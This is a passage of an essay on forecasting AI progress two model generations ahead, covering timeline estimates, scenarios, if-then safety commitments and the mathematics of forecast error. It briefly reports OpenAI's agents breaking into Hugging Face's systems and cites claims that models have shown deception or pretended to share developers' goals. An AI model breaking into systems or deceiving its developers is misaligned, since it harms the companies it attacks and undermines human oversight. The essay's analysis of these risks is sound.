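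In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that the paradox has no predictive power. AI researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until performance jumped around 2012. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that AI can master without common sense and real-world feedback. His objections weaken Erdil's guesses about the order in which AI will master tasks, but the 10% estimate doesn't depend on that order.

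### Possible, but when?

A more basic objection is that showing something can happen doesn't show when it will. The human brain was just as good a proof of possibility in 1950 as it is now. The date in Erdil's calculation comes from two further assumptions: the thousandfold growth in computation and the even spread of probability up to 10^45. If the ceiling were 10^36, the same method would give 50% instead of 20%, before he halves it.

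Erdil's own work shows that we can know something is possible and still know little about when it will happen. Seven weeks later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, with about a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He based these figures on trends. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people can do remotely, and calculated that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that much annual revenue in seven to eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. He then allowed for a slowdown like the one internet companies went through after 2000.

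Other forecasters who agree about what is possible disagree even more about when it will happen. *AI Timelines*, a discussion between Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, gives their median estimates of how long it will be before AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

One reply is to combine the possibility with a measured rate, as Cotra did in her 2020 "Bio Anchors" report. Using the brain and evolution as reference points, she estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then how quickly developers would reach that amount. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she arrived at a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky agrees with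 most of the criticisms he has heard of her method but still finds it useful for setting bounds.

A good argument that something is possible can still give a bad date if one rate is wrong. Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks most of her assumptions held up well, but that her central date now looks about 20 years too late. This is mainly because she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates put the figure at 200%. Together with smaller errors, this led her to expect effective computing power for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

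The other reply is that a possibility can be worth preparing for even if no one knows when it will happen. Like Ord, Alexander objects to treating uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual. Change could just as easily come sooner than forecast, as it apparently did in Cotra's case. Narayanan has doubts about prediction, but one of his examples supports this reply. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he says there was little reason to doubt that the technology would eventually work. He thinks governments should have started planning then for the drivers who would lose their jobs.

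Narayanan concludes that nobody needs to predict breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly. Electric power, for example, took about 40 years to replace steam in factories. This argument works well for effects that require companies to rebuild their operations, but less well for abilities that a few people could misuse as soon as a model is available.

Erdil's argument is much weaker for a forecast of two generations than for a forecast of ten years. He recommends his method for predictions more than a few years ahead, and two generations at OpenAI's recent pace take just over two years. Most of his historical examples also took about a decade to go wrong. If computation grows a thousandfold over five years at a steady rate, it grows about 20-fold in 26 months, and his method then gives only about a 4% chance of human-level AI within two generations. That estimate depends on all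 the assumptions behind his 10%.

If AI can already do a task some of the time, a planner should forecast progress by extending the trend. If no model can do the task yet, the planner shouldn't assume that will still be true in two generations, but has no good way to predict when it will change.

### Writing the assumptions down

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains why the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, puts its assumptions about dates into a mathematical model that anyone can inspect. People who weigh dozens of arguments in their heads have trouble combining them into one view or explaining how they did it. With an explicit model, readers can replace each assumption with their own. Forecasters can see which arguments deserve the most attention, and they can use new evidence more easily because they know which number it affects. The group admits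 that only some of the numbers come from data and that the rest are guesses.

The model starts from the trend in METR's task time horizons. The forecasters guess how long a time horizon an AI would need to do all the coding at a leading AI company, and work out when the trend will reach it. They then move that date later because growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow, and earlier because AI may speed up AI research and each doubling of the time horizon may become easier than the last. If METR publishes a surprising result or companies cut their spending on chips, the forecasters know which part of the calculation to revise.

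Cotra's report is a good example of why this helps. She estimated each rate separately, so later analysts could find the least accurate one. With only her final date of around 2050, they could have said she was wrong but not which estimate to fix. In 2025 John Crox compared her rates, and those in a successor model by Tom Davidson, with newer figures from Epoch AI. When he put the new figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from the 2040s to 2030.

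The AI Futures Project's own revisions are less reassuring. When it rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later. Most of the change came from a new way of modelling how AI speeds up AI research, and the group says the rebuild changed its views more than new evidence did. A sceptic could fairly say that the earlier date reflected the modellers' choices more than the facts about AI. But outsiders found some of the model's faults because they could see how it worked. In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, credits two critics with prompting corrections. He rejects the claim by one of them, who writes as titotal, that this kind of work has little value.

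New evidence soon moved the forecast back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published about three months after the new model, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the next update, in August 2026, the dates were slightly earlier again and the group felt somewhat more confident. However, the group told a reader that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average but could easily increase it.

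These revisions of three to five years are longer than the 26 months that two generations now take. A change in the forecasting model alone could therefore move an ability's predicted arrival from the next generation to well beyond the one after it. Explicit models make a forecast easier to correct, but people who rely on one need to be able to change their plans when it changes.

### Guesses that help even when they are wrong

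A robotics worker wrote *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* in October 2023, when they were about to choose a project that would last several years. They spent a few days writing down what they expected from AI in each year to 2026, and rated most of the guesses 40–70% likely. They didn't expect the list to be very accurate, but were surprised by how much it helped. It turned a vague belief that something would get better into an estimate of when it would be practical.

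Putting a date on a forecast helps people plan. Someone who believes only that robots will improve can't tell whether to start a warehouse-robot company now or in three years. If they predict that such robots will be useful but unreliable by 2026, they have to ask whether the company could survive until then. Percentages also help them judge a plan that depends on several guesses. If three independent guesses each have a 55% chance of coming true, the chance that all three do is only about 17%.

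When the author reviewed the list 27 months later, the guesses had come true about as often as expected. But the list left out models that reason at length before they answer, which became the leading approach about a year after the author wrote it. The author was also too optimistic about robotics, their own field, where a wrong date could do the most damage. A founder who trusted it might have hired people for a market that didn't exist yet. The author called the exercise useful before anyone could check most of the dates, so their account shows that it clarified their thinking but not that it led to a better decision.

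Some lessons from a forecast don't depend on its dates. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team spent a while trying to write a second ending in which things go well even if making AI safe takes longer than a two- or three-month pause. They couldn't write a realistic one because it required more international cooperation than they found plausible. That problem would be just as serious if the AI systems in the story arrived in 2035. The team also hoped others would respond with their own scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

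Forecasters can also limit themselves to a few specific tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gives dated probabilities that AI will complete particular tasks from their own work, such as rebuilding the web interface for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. A task counts as complete only if the researcher would want to use the result in practice. Even if the dates are off by a year, such forecasts can help people decide which parts of their job to learn to delegate to AI first.

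The time a forecast takes varies a great deal too. The robotics worker spent a few days on a decision that would affect several years of work, so even a slightly better decision would have justified the time. *AI 2027* took more than a year, with three people eventually working on it full-time. A project of that size has to help many people besides its authors to be worth the effort.

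## The case for ranges, scenarios and triggers instead of a single guess

Some people think later models are worth planning for but don't think any plan should depend on a single forecast of them. They use ranges and scenarios to prepare for several outcomes, and triggers to set in advance what would make them change course. Planners can then act without agreeing on what GPT-8 will be like, though a trigger still depends on a forecast of how fast capabilities will rise.

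### Wide ranges

Nicholas Carlini, who researches the security of language models, was about to join Anthropic when he published *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He describes two futures that wouldn't surprise him. In one, language models do most or all economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years. In the other, the models of 2030 are cheaper and more capable than those of 2025, but they haven't radically changed anything. He expects something in between, but thinks it would be a mistake to rule out either extreme.

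Carlini's case for the high end is that nobody has found a firm limit on what language models can do. Physics explains why a tower or a hot-air balloon can't reach the moon, but he knows of no such law for language models. People have named particular things that models would never do, and models have since done many of them. Carlini underestimated them too. From about 2018 to 2021 he thought of language models as toys, and even GPT-3 didn't change his mind.

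For the low end, Carlini cites the American space programme. NASA's funding grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the four years after that. Within another five years, space had lost half its share of government spending, though anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected a base on the moon. Carlini thinks AI has also advanced largely through increased spending, so progress could slow if investors lose patience.

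A forecast that AI may level off or may surpass every expert covers almost any result, so a ministry can't write a budget from it. Carlini therefore lists signs that would point to one future or the other. If progress was going to speed up, he expected developers to train new models on the outputs of existing ones within a year or two. If it was going to level off, he expected more releases like GPT-4.5, which scored only slightly better than GPT-4, and then a fall in funding.

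Developers have since trained models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models produced themselves, as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But that sign was a weak test, because a sign helps a planner choose between two futures only if it is much more likely in one than in the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek had done something very similar before Carlini wrote, by training a model on the hard problems it got right.

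Carlini also asks sceptics to write down one thing that would change their minds if a model did it. His suggestions include learning a programming language from its manual and producing new knowledge. AI had settled century-old conjectures by August 2026, so anyone who had chosen new knowledge would have reason to change their mind, although Carlini admits that "new" is hard to define because most new ideas combine old ones.

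Carlini had already built a tool for keeping such promises. *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) is an online questionnaire with about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability that something will happen, and half for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini offers to email people their predictions every January from 2026 to 2030, so that they remember what they once thought impossible.

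A well-calibrated person who answers 15 of the range questions should expect to miss one or two. If the questions were independent, they would miss five or more only about 1% of the time, so someone who misses five has good reason to widen their ranges. But a single surprising model could cause several misses at once, which makes five misses weaker evidence that the ranges are too narrow. A person could also avoid every miss by giving very wide ranges, so a comparison of two forecasters has to include the width of their ranges as well as their misses.

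### Scenarios

A government can't tell from a range of benchmark scores what it would have to deal with at either end. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They describe four broad ways that AI could develop, based on a review of research, interviews with experts and an extension of past trends.

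| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What could lead there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment drops | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Existing methods still bring gains, but smaller ones | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
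| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and new methods overcome some weaknesses | Moore's law, under which chips doubled in power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work | Technical breakthroughs, and AI that helps to develop AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

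Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030, and the evidence wasn't strong enough to rule any of them out. Bengio and colleagues adopted the same four scenarios for the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. They call contingency planning across scenarios essential, because a government that plans for only one may be unprepared for a new capability or may overreact to an advance that never becomes practical.

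Scenarios go out of date too. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their lowest scenario capabilities stay at about their October 2025 level until 2030. GPT-6 Astra has since scored about 16 points above GPT-5 on the ECI. Progress could still stall, but now at a higher level, so anyone using these scenarios should raise the lowest one.

People who write scenarios also have to decide which futures to leave out. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has explained how its staff did this. They listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other. They turned each one into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff dropped those they considered inconsistent,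 implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types.

One of their rules excludes an escalating AI race between the United States and China in any world where AI can't speed up research that much. That rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The staff also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this because they thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the set small, not because they considered these futures unlikely. A reader who judged the danger by counting scenarios would therefore overestimate it.

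Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to defence planning and advise planners to favour scenarios that people haven't adequately prepared for. They add that planning for a hard case often produces tools that also help in easier ones. This is good advice for choosing what to rehearse, but a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on each scenario also needs at least a rough estimate of how likely each one is.

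### Policies that suit several futures

Probabilities matter less if one policy works tolerably well in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues give examples for governments: building technical expertise, being able to test AI systems, tracking how capabilities change, and having forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on when capabilities arrive. Strict safety rules in the near future make sense only if dangerous capabilities will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if they won't.

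Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, although they expect AI to change society over decades. They recommend resilience, meaning improving society's ability to cope with harm, including harm nobody foresaw. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after an attack is safer whether the attacker used a 2026 model, a 2030 model or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of drastic measures that would help only if the most alarming forecasts came true. For much the same reason, Ball prefers small steps that would help in almost any future.

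Such a policy can require little forecasting, as the example of a hypothetical agency shows. If the agency does nothing, it loses nothing if AI progress stalls and $100 million if progress accelerates. A full defence programme costs $40 million either way. A small programme that the agency can expand later costs $10 million if progress stalls and $45 million, including the expansion, if progress accelerates. The small programme has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of acceleration is between about 15% and 86%, so an official who puts that chance at 20% and one who puts it at 80% should both choose it.

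They would no longer agree if the small programme were expensive or slow to expand. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution, because each extra safeguard looks minor beside a disaster. The harms of caution are harder to see. Rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

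They suggest different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond as soon as a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the model isn't on sale yet. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, but governments need years to set up retraining and extend unemployment insurance, so they have to start preparing earlier. Even a policy that responds to observed events may therefore require someone to look several years ahead.

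### If-then commitments

AI developers have turned triggers into company policy. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place. Karnofsky's version in a later Carnegie paper (2024) includes a promise to delay deployment if necessary. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until the developer can reliably stop the model from doing so.

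People who disagree about when a dangerous model will arrive can sign the same conditional commitment. Someone who expects one next year wants the protections ready, and someone who expects one in 2040 gives up little by signing, because they don't expect the condition to be met before then. Karnofsky presents these commitments as a way to prepare for serious risks without slowing development unnecessarily.

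OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework identifies areas of serious risk, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and sets the safeguards a model needs before release. Its top two capability levels are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

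A trigger is useless if people redefine it once a model reaches it. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, and the post concludes that companies should pause. But it is easy to pick conditions in hindsight that models have already met, and nobody in 2020 had agreed to these.

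Sarma and colleagues draw a different lesson from similar evidence. They want a trigger to prompt a reassessment instead of an automatic response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people argue about what they mean once a model crosses them. AI systems have passed professional exams and topped benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. A reassessment is less likely than an automatic response to set off the wrong action, but it also gives a reluctant government or company another chance to do nothing.

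Companies can abandon their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains if-then commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who relies on a voluntary trigger has to predict both what a company's models will be able to do and whether the company will keep its promise when doing so hurts its business.

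### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI announced its first model with a High cybersecurity rating on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, just under seven months later. That is about half of the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

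The specific warning about Astra came much later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards more heavily and tightening its internal controls, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

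The framework led OpenAI to restrict access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools. The company warned that the new safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a false alarm could slow or stop a customer's task, even one unrelated to security. With more notice, OpenAI might have been able to reduce these errors, although some false alarms are probably unavoidable.

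OpenAI could also hold Astra back until the protections were ready, but most of those who depend on a trigger, such as hospitals and electricity companies, can't delay a model's release. If one of them needs a year to replace vulnerable software and starts when a developer announces a High rating, a seven-month gap leaves it five months late. Starting at the first warning about Astra would have left it about 11 months late.

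Serious harm can also come before the trigger is reached. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that Astra wasn't involved, and the company had not rated any other model Critical. After the break-in, OpenAI was still working on monitoring and containment that might have prevented it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident and the early evidence about Astra together made this work more urgent.

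### Choosing a trigger needs a forecast of pace

A trigger protects people only if capabilities take longer to rise from the trigger level to the dangerous level than people take to notice and respond. The minimum safe gap between the two levels is

gap = pace × (time to detect + lead time)

Suppose a response takes 12 months to prepare and testers need one month to confirm that a model has reached the trigger. If the top ECI score rises by 15 points a year, the trigger must be about 16 points below the dangerous level. At 8 points a year, the rate before April 2024, about 9 points would be enough. A planner who set the trigger for the slower rate would have only about seven of the 13 months needed if scores rose at the faster rate.

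Planners who rely on triggers still have to forecast the pace of progress, but that is much easier than predicting what a distant model will be able to do. Pace is a single number with a history, and planners can check it every few months. They can also allow for error by setting the trigger lower, which costs some money if progress is slow but doesn't leave anyone unprotected. Planners can't add a similar margin to a list of predicted abilities if the list omits the one that matters.

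This reply works best for abilities that improve steadily. Bengio and colleagues point out that some have appeared suddenly even while overall performance rose smoothly. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. If a dangerous ability appeared this way, a model could pass the trigger and the dangerous level at the same time. The ECI is also an average over many benchmarks, so its pace may be a poor guide to progress in cyberattacks or biology.

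Infrequent testing also wastes part of the gap. If an agency tests models once a year, a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed for almost 12 months. Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments will be too slow if major new capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and want governments to track several indicators continuously.

Planners still have to name the ability that worries them, but they can do so long before they can predict when it will arrive. When OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, GPT-4 was its newest numbered flagship. The framework already covered cybersecurity risks, but it gave no date for when they would become critical. GPT-6, two generations after GPT-4, reached the Critical level 33 months later. But a defence that took 18 months to build would have had to be started by March 2025, five months before GPT-5 came out, and whoever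 approved the money would have needed at least a rough date.

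## How fast forecast error grows with distance

A forecast two model generations ahead is usually less accurate than a forecast one generation ahead, but stopping at the next model makes sense only if it is much less accurate. If the typical error grew tenfold between 13 and 26 months, the second generation would hardly be worth forecasting. If the error grew by half while the expected progress doubled, it would be smaller in proportion to the progress. Either can happen, depending on where the error comes from.

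### A steady trend with random shocks

The simplest case is a steady trend with random surprises. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the error for the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. The same mathematics applies to anything that changes at a roughly constant average rate, such as the top ECI score or the logarithm of a task time horizon. They use a random walk with drift:

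y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the quantity in period t, μ is the average change per period (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock. The effect of a shock lasts. If a new model scores three points above the trend, progress continues from that higher score instead of falling back to the old line. People who reason only about the next model worry about this compounding.

When a forecaster measures the average change over the last m periods and extends it τ periods ahead, part of the error comes from the τ shocks that haven't happened yet. Some are good and some bad, so they partly cancel out. If the shocks are independent and each has a variance (average squared distance from its mean) of K², their sum has a variance of τK², because their variances add up.

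The rest of the error comes from measuring the trend. The forecaster's rate is an average of m past changes, and each of those contains a shock, so the rate has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster then repeats the same mistake in every future period, and nothing cancels out. The total mistake is τ times as large, which makes its variance τ² times as large. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two variances add:

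error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The typical error is the square root of this. Farmer and Lafond also multiply by a correction factor because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same data, but the factor doesn't depend on τ, so it doesn't affect how error grows.

Suppose the top ECI score rises by 15 points a year, each quarter brings a shock of about 2 points, and the forecaster has 12 quarters of data. For a forecast four quarters ahead, τ + τ²/m is 4 + 16/12, or about 5.3. For eight quarters it is 8 + 64/12, or about 13.3. The forecaster should expect a gain of 15 points in one year, give or take 4.6, and 30 points in two years, give or take 7.3. The typical error grows by a factor of about 1.6 while the expected gain doubles, so the error falls from 31% of the gain to 24%.

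Multiplying the chances of being right at each step makes a two-step forecast look worse than it does in this model, because that method treats each forecast as either right or wrong. When the forecast is a score, a disappointing generation can offset a surprisingly good one. In this model, doubling the distance at most doubles the typical error. The error grows by a factor of 1.4 if the forecaster knows the rate of improvement exactly, and by nearly 2 if there is hardly any past data.

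### How well the formula worked for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past yearly costs for 53 technologies, including computer memory, beer and DNA sequencing. At each date, they measured the trend over the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with distance about as the formula says they should, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. When Farmer and Lafond assumed that good years tend to follow good years, so that shocks cancel out less, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. The same assumption barely changes the quarterly example, where the typical error at two years is 1.63 times the error at one year, compared with 1.58 times without it.

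The researchers dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because those 13 showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. This makes the results look somewhat better than a real forecaster could have managed, since someone forecasting in the middle of the record couldn't have known which trends would last. But the remaining 53 include several whose trends changed abruptly, and the formula still described the errors well.

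The study also gives a reason to expect large errors in AI forecasts at every distance. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, with yearly shocks of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half a year on average, and its yearly shocks were about 40 times as large as those for milk. If AI follows the same pattern, a forecast for the next model could already be poor, and a forecast for the model after that could be only moderately worse.

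### When the rate is wrong or changes

The formula assumes that the rate of progress was constant throughout the past period and will stay the same. If forecasters don't know which past period to use, their uncertainty about the rate is larger than K²/m. Someone who expects the top ECI score to keep rising by 15 points a year, but sees it return to its earlier rate of 8, will be wrong by 7 points after one year and 14 after two. The forecast error caused by a wrong rate grows in proportion to distance, so it doesn't shrink as a share of the expected gain.

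If the rate of progress changes after a forecast is made, the change adds more error to a longer forecast. Suppose a forecast assumes progress of 15 points a year, but progress slows to 8 points a year nine months after the forecast. At one year, the slowdown has lasted only three months, and the forecast is less than 2 points too high. At two years, it is nearly 9 points too high, five times the one-year error.

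The rate could also change slightly at random each quarter. A change in the first quarter affects growth in all τ quarters, a change in the second affects τ − 1, and so on. If the changes are independent and equally large on average, the error variance after τ quarters is proportional to 1² + 2² + … + τ². This sum is 30 for four quarters and 204 for eight, so the typical error is about 2.6 times as large at eight quarters as at four. Farmer and Lafond note that squared errors can grow faster than τ² when the rate varies, although they found no strong sign of this in their data.

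The case for forecasting only the next model is much stronger if the rate of AI progress is unstable than if progress fluctuates around a steady rate.

### One record, three doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of past period. METR found that the 50% task time horizon had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. If it doubles every 89 days, it will double about 4.4 times in thirteen months (about 396 days), growing by a factor of about 22.

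| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over 13 months | Growth over 26 months | Time horizon after 26 months, starting from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 22 times | 475 times | 48 working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 8 times | 66 times | 7 working weeks |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4 times | 16 times | 1.6 working weeks |

One generation ahead, the highest forecast of task length is about 5 times the lowest. Two generations ahead, it is about 29 times the lowest. Measured in doublings of task length, the gap only about doubles, from 2.4 to 4.9. The ratio grows faster because each extra doubling multiplies it by two.

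Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. All three rates imply that models will complete a one-week task with a 50% success rate within 26 months. For a one-month task, the two fastest rates imply that they will and the slowest implies that they won't.

A planner can also forecast when models will reach a given task length. Starting from four hours, models reach 40-hour tasks after about 10, 14 or 21 months, depending on the rate, and 160-hour tasks after about 16, 23 or 34 months. The gap between the earliest and latest dates widens from about 12 months to about 19. That gap is still serious for anyone whose preparations take a year, but it is much easier to plan around than a factor of 29 in task length.

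METR later corrected some of the data, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). A correction of that size to the latest models can matter more for a distant forecast than for a near one, because it lowers both the starting point and the measured growth rate. As a rough illustration, if a two-year trend has a doubling time of 89 days, cutting only its last value by 20% raises the doubling time to about 93 days. The predicted growth then falls from about 22 times to 19 over 13 months, and from about 475 times to 375 over 26 months.

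### What a confidence interval leaves out

The extrapolation by Ho and colleagues, at 0.55 capability units a year (0.45 to 0.67), has a narrower range than METR's three rates. Their formula for converting capability C into a task time horizon in minutes is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

At the central rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 9 in 13 months and about 81 in 26. The top of the interval gives a time horizon 2.4 times that of the bottom after one generation, and 5.8 times after two. For METR's rates, the corresponding ratios are 5 and 29.

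The ranges differ because Ho and colleagues fit one line through the whole record. Their interval shows how precisely the data determine the slope of that line. It doesn't account for the possibility that progress before 2024 is a poor guide to progress after it. Someone who reads the interval as the full range of likely outcomes will be too confident, especially about forecasts further ahead.

Their forecast for October 2028 also assumes that the conversion formula still works for tasks far longer than those used to fit it. The formula converts GPT-5's capability score to a time horizon of about three hours, and the forecast score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours. An error of 0.1 in the score changes the predicted time horizon by about 45%. The central forecast of 17 weeks appears to count all 168 hours in a week, since 1,900 hours is 11 weeks at that rate but 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. A planner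 who read it as 17 working weeks would underestimate the time horizon by a factor of about four.

The other assumption is that one number can describe a model's capabilities. This works reasonably well on average, with a mean R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several other Claude models scored lower than predicted on a test of reasoning about images.

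### Errors from choosing the wrong model

Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the trend, and the same past data can fit several shapes. In the METR example, each doubling takes as long as the last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues for a trend that speeds up, because AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite.

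Suppose the current doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After 13 months, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of about 11, compared with 8 if the doubling time stayed constant. After 26 months, the factors would be about 440 and 66. It may therefore be hard to tell from the next model whether the doubling time is shrinking, even though the two forecasts for the model after it differ by a factor of almost seven.

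The choice of model can shift a forecast by several years. With median settings, the AI Futures Project's earlier model predicted the full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 rebuild predicted 2032, mostly because the project had changed the model, not the data. A statistical interval around the earlier forecast wouldn't have accounted for this shift, because such intervals are calculated as if the model's structure were correct.

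Changing the structure of a forecasting model can also make its predicted date earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043 when he updated Cotra's model to allow for AI that improves itself.

Forecasters can add a margin for mistakes nobody has found yet, as Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, did with both versions of the model. The old model gave December 2028 with his settings, but he used 2030 and later thought the adjustment had been right. The new model gave late 2030, and he moved his median to mid-2032, partly for unknown errors and partly because developers might run short of data. He put a 10% chance on full coding automation by mid-2027 and a 10% chance on it taking until after 2085. That range spans nearly six decades, but its early end was only about 18 months away when he published it. Anyone who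 needed to guard against a one-in-ten risk had reason to start preparing, whatever they thought of the median.

Averaging several models helps less than expected because different models can make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two standard methods for forecasting costs. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall steadily with time, while under Wright's law they fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasters who apply different formulas to the same few years of rapid progress could easily make similar errors too.

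### Judging new models against old ones

Direct evidence on how distance affects error in AI forecasts is scarce, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a related test. The researchers tried to estimate a new model's capability from tasks that strong models already solve. They gave a language model judge two correct solutions to the same task, one by the new model and one by an older reference model of known capability, and asked which came from the more capable model. They used comparisons between reference models to convert the judge's answers into a capability estimate, then checked that estimate against the new model's results on harder tasks, which the judge hadn't seen.

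To test how the age of the reference models affects error, the researchers kept the same eight target models, from early 2026, and replaced the reference models with older ones. They divided model releases into half-year periods and used only science questions for this test. With reference models from late 2025, one period earlier, the average squared error was 0.25. With models from early 2025 it was 0.47, and with models from 2023 it was 10.39.

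Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.5 capability units at one period, 0.7 at two, and 3.2 with the oldest references. The error at two periods is about 1.4 times as large as at one, much as it would be in a steady trend with random shocks. But the error with the oldest references is roughly equal to the gap in science capability between the average 2023 model and the average target. At that distance, the judge did no better than someone who assumed there had been no progress.

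In a second experiment, the researchers kept the reference models fixed and judged targets up to two periods older or newer. The average squared error was 0.14 at one period and 0.59 at two, so the typical error (the square root) roughly doubled. Targets older than the references were as hard to judge as newer ones, which suggests that the judge had trouble with models that differed from the references.

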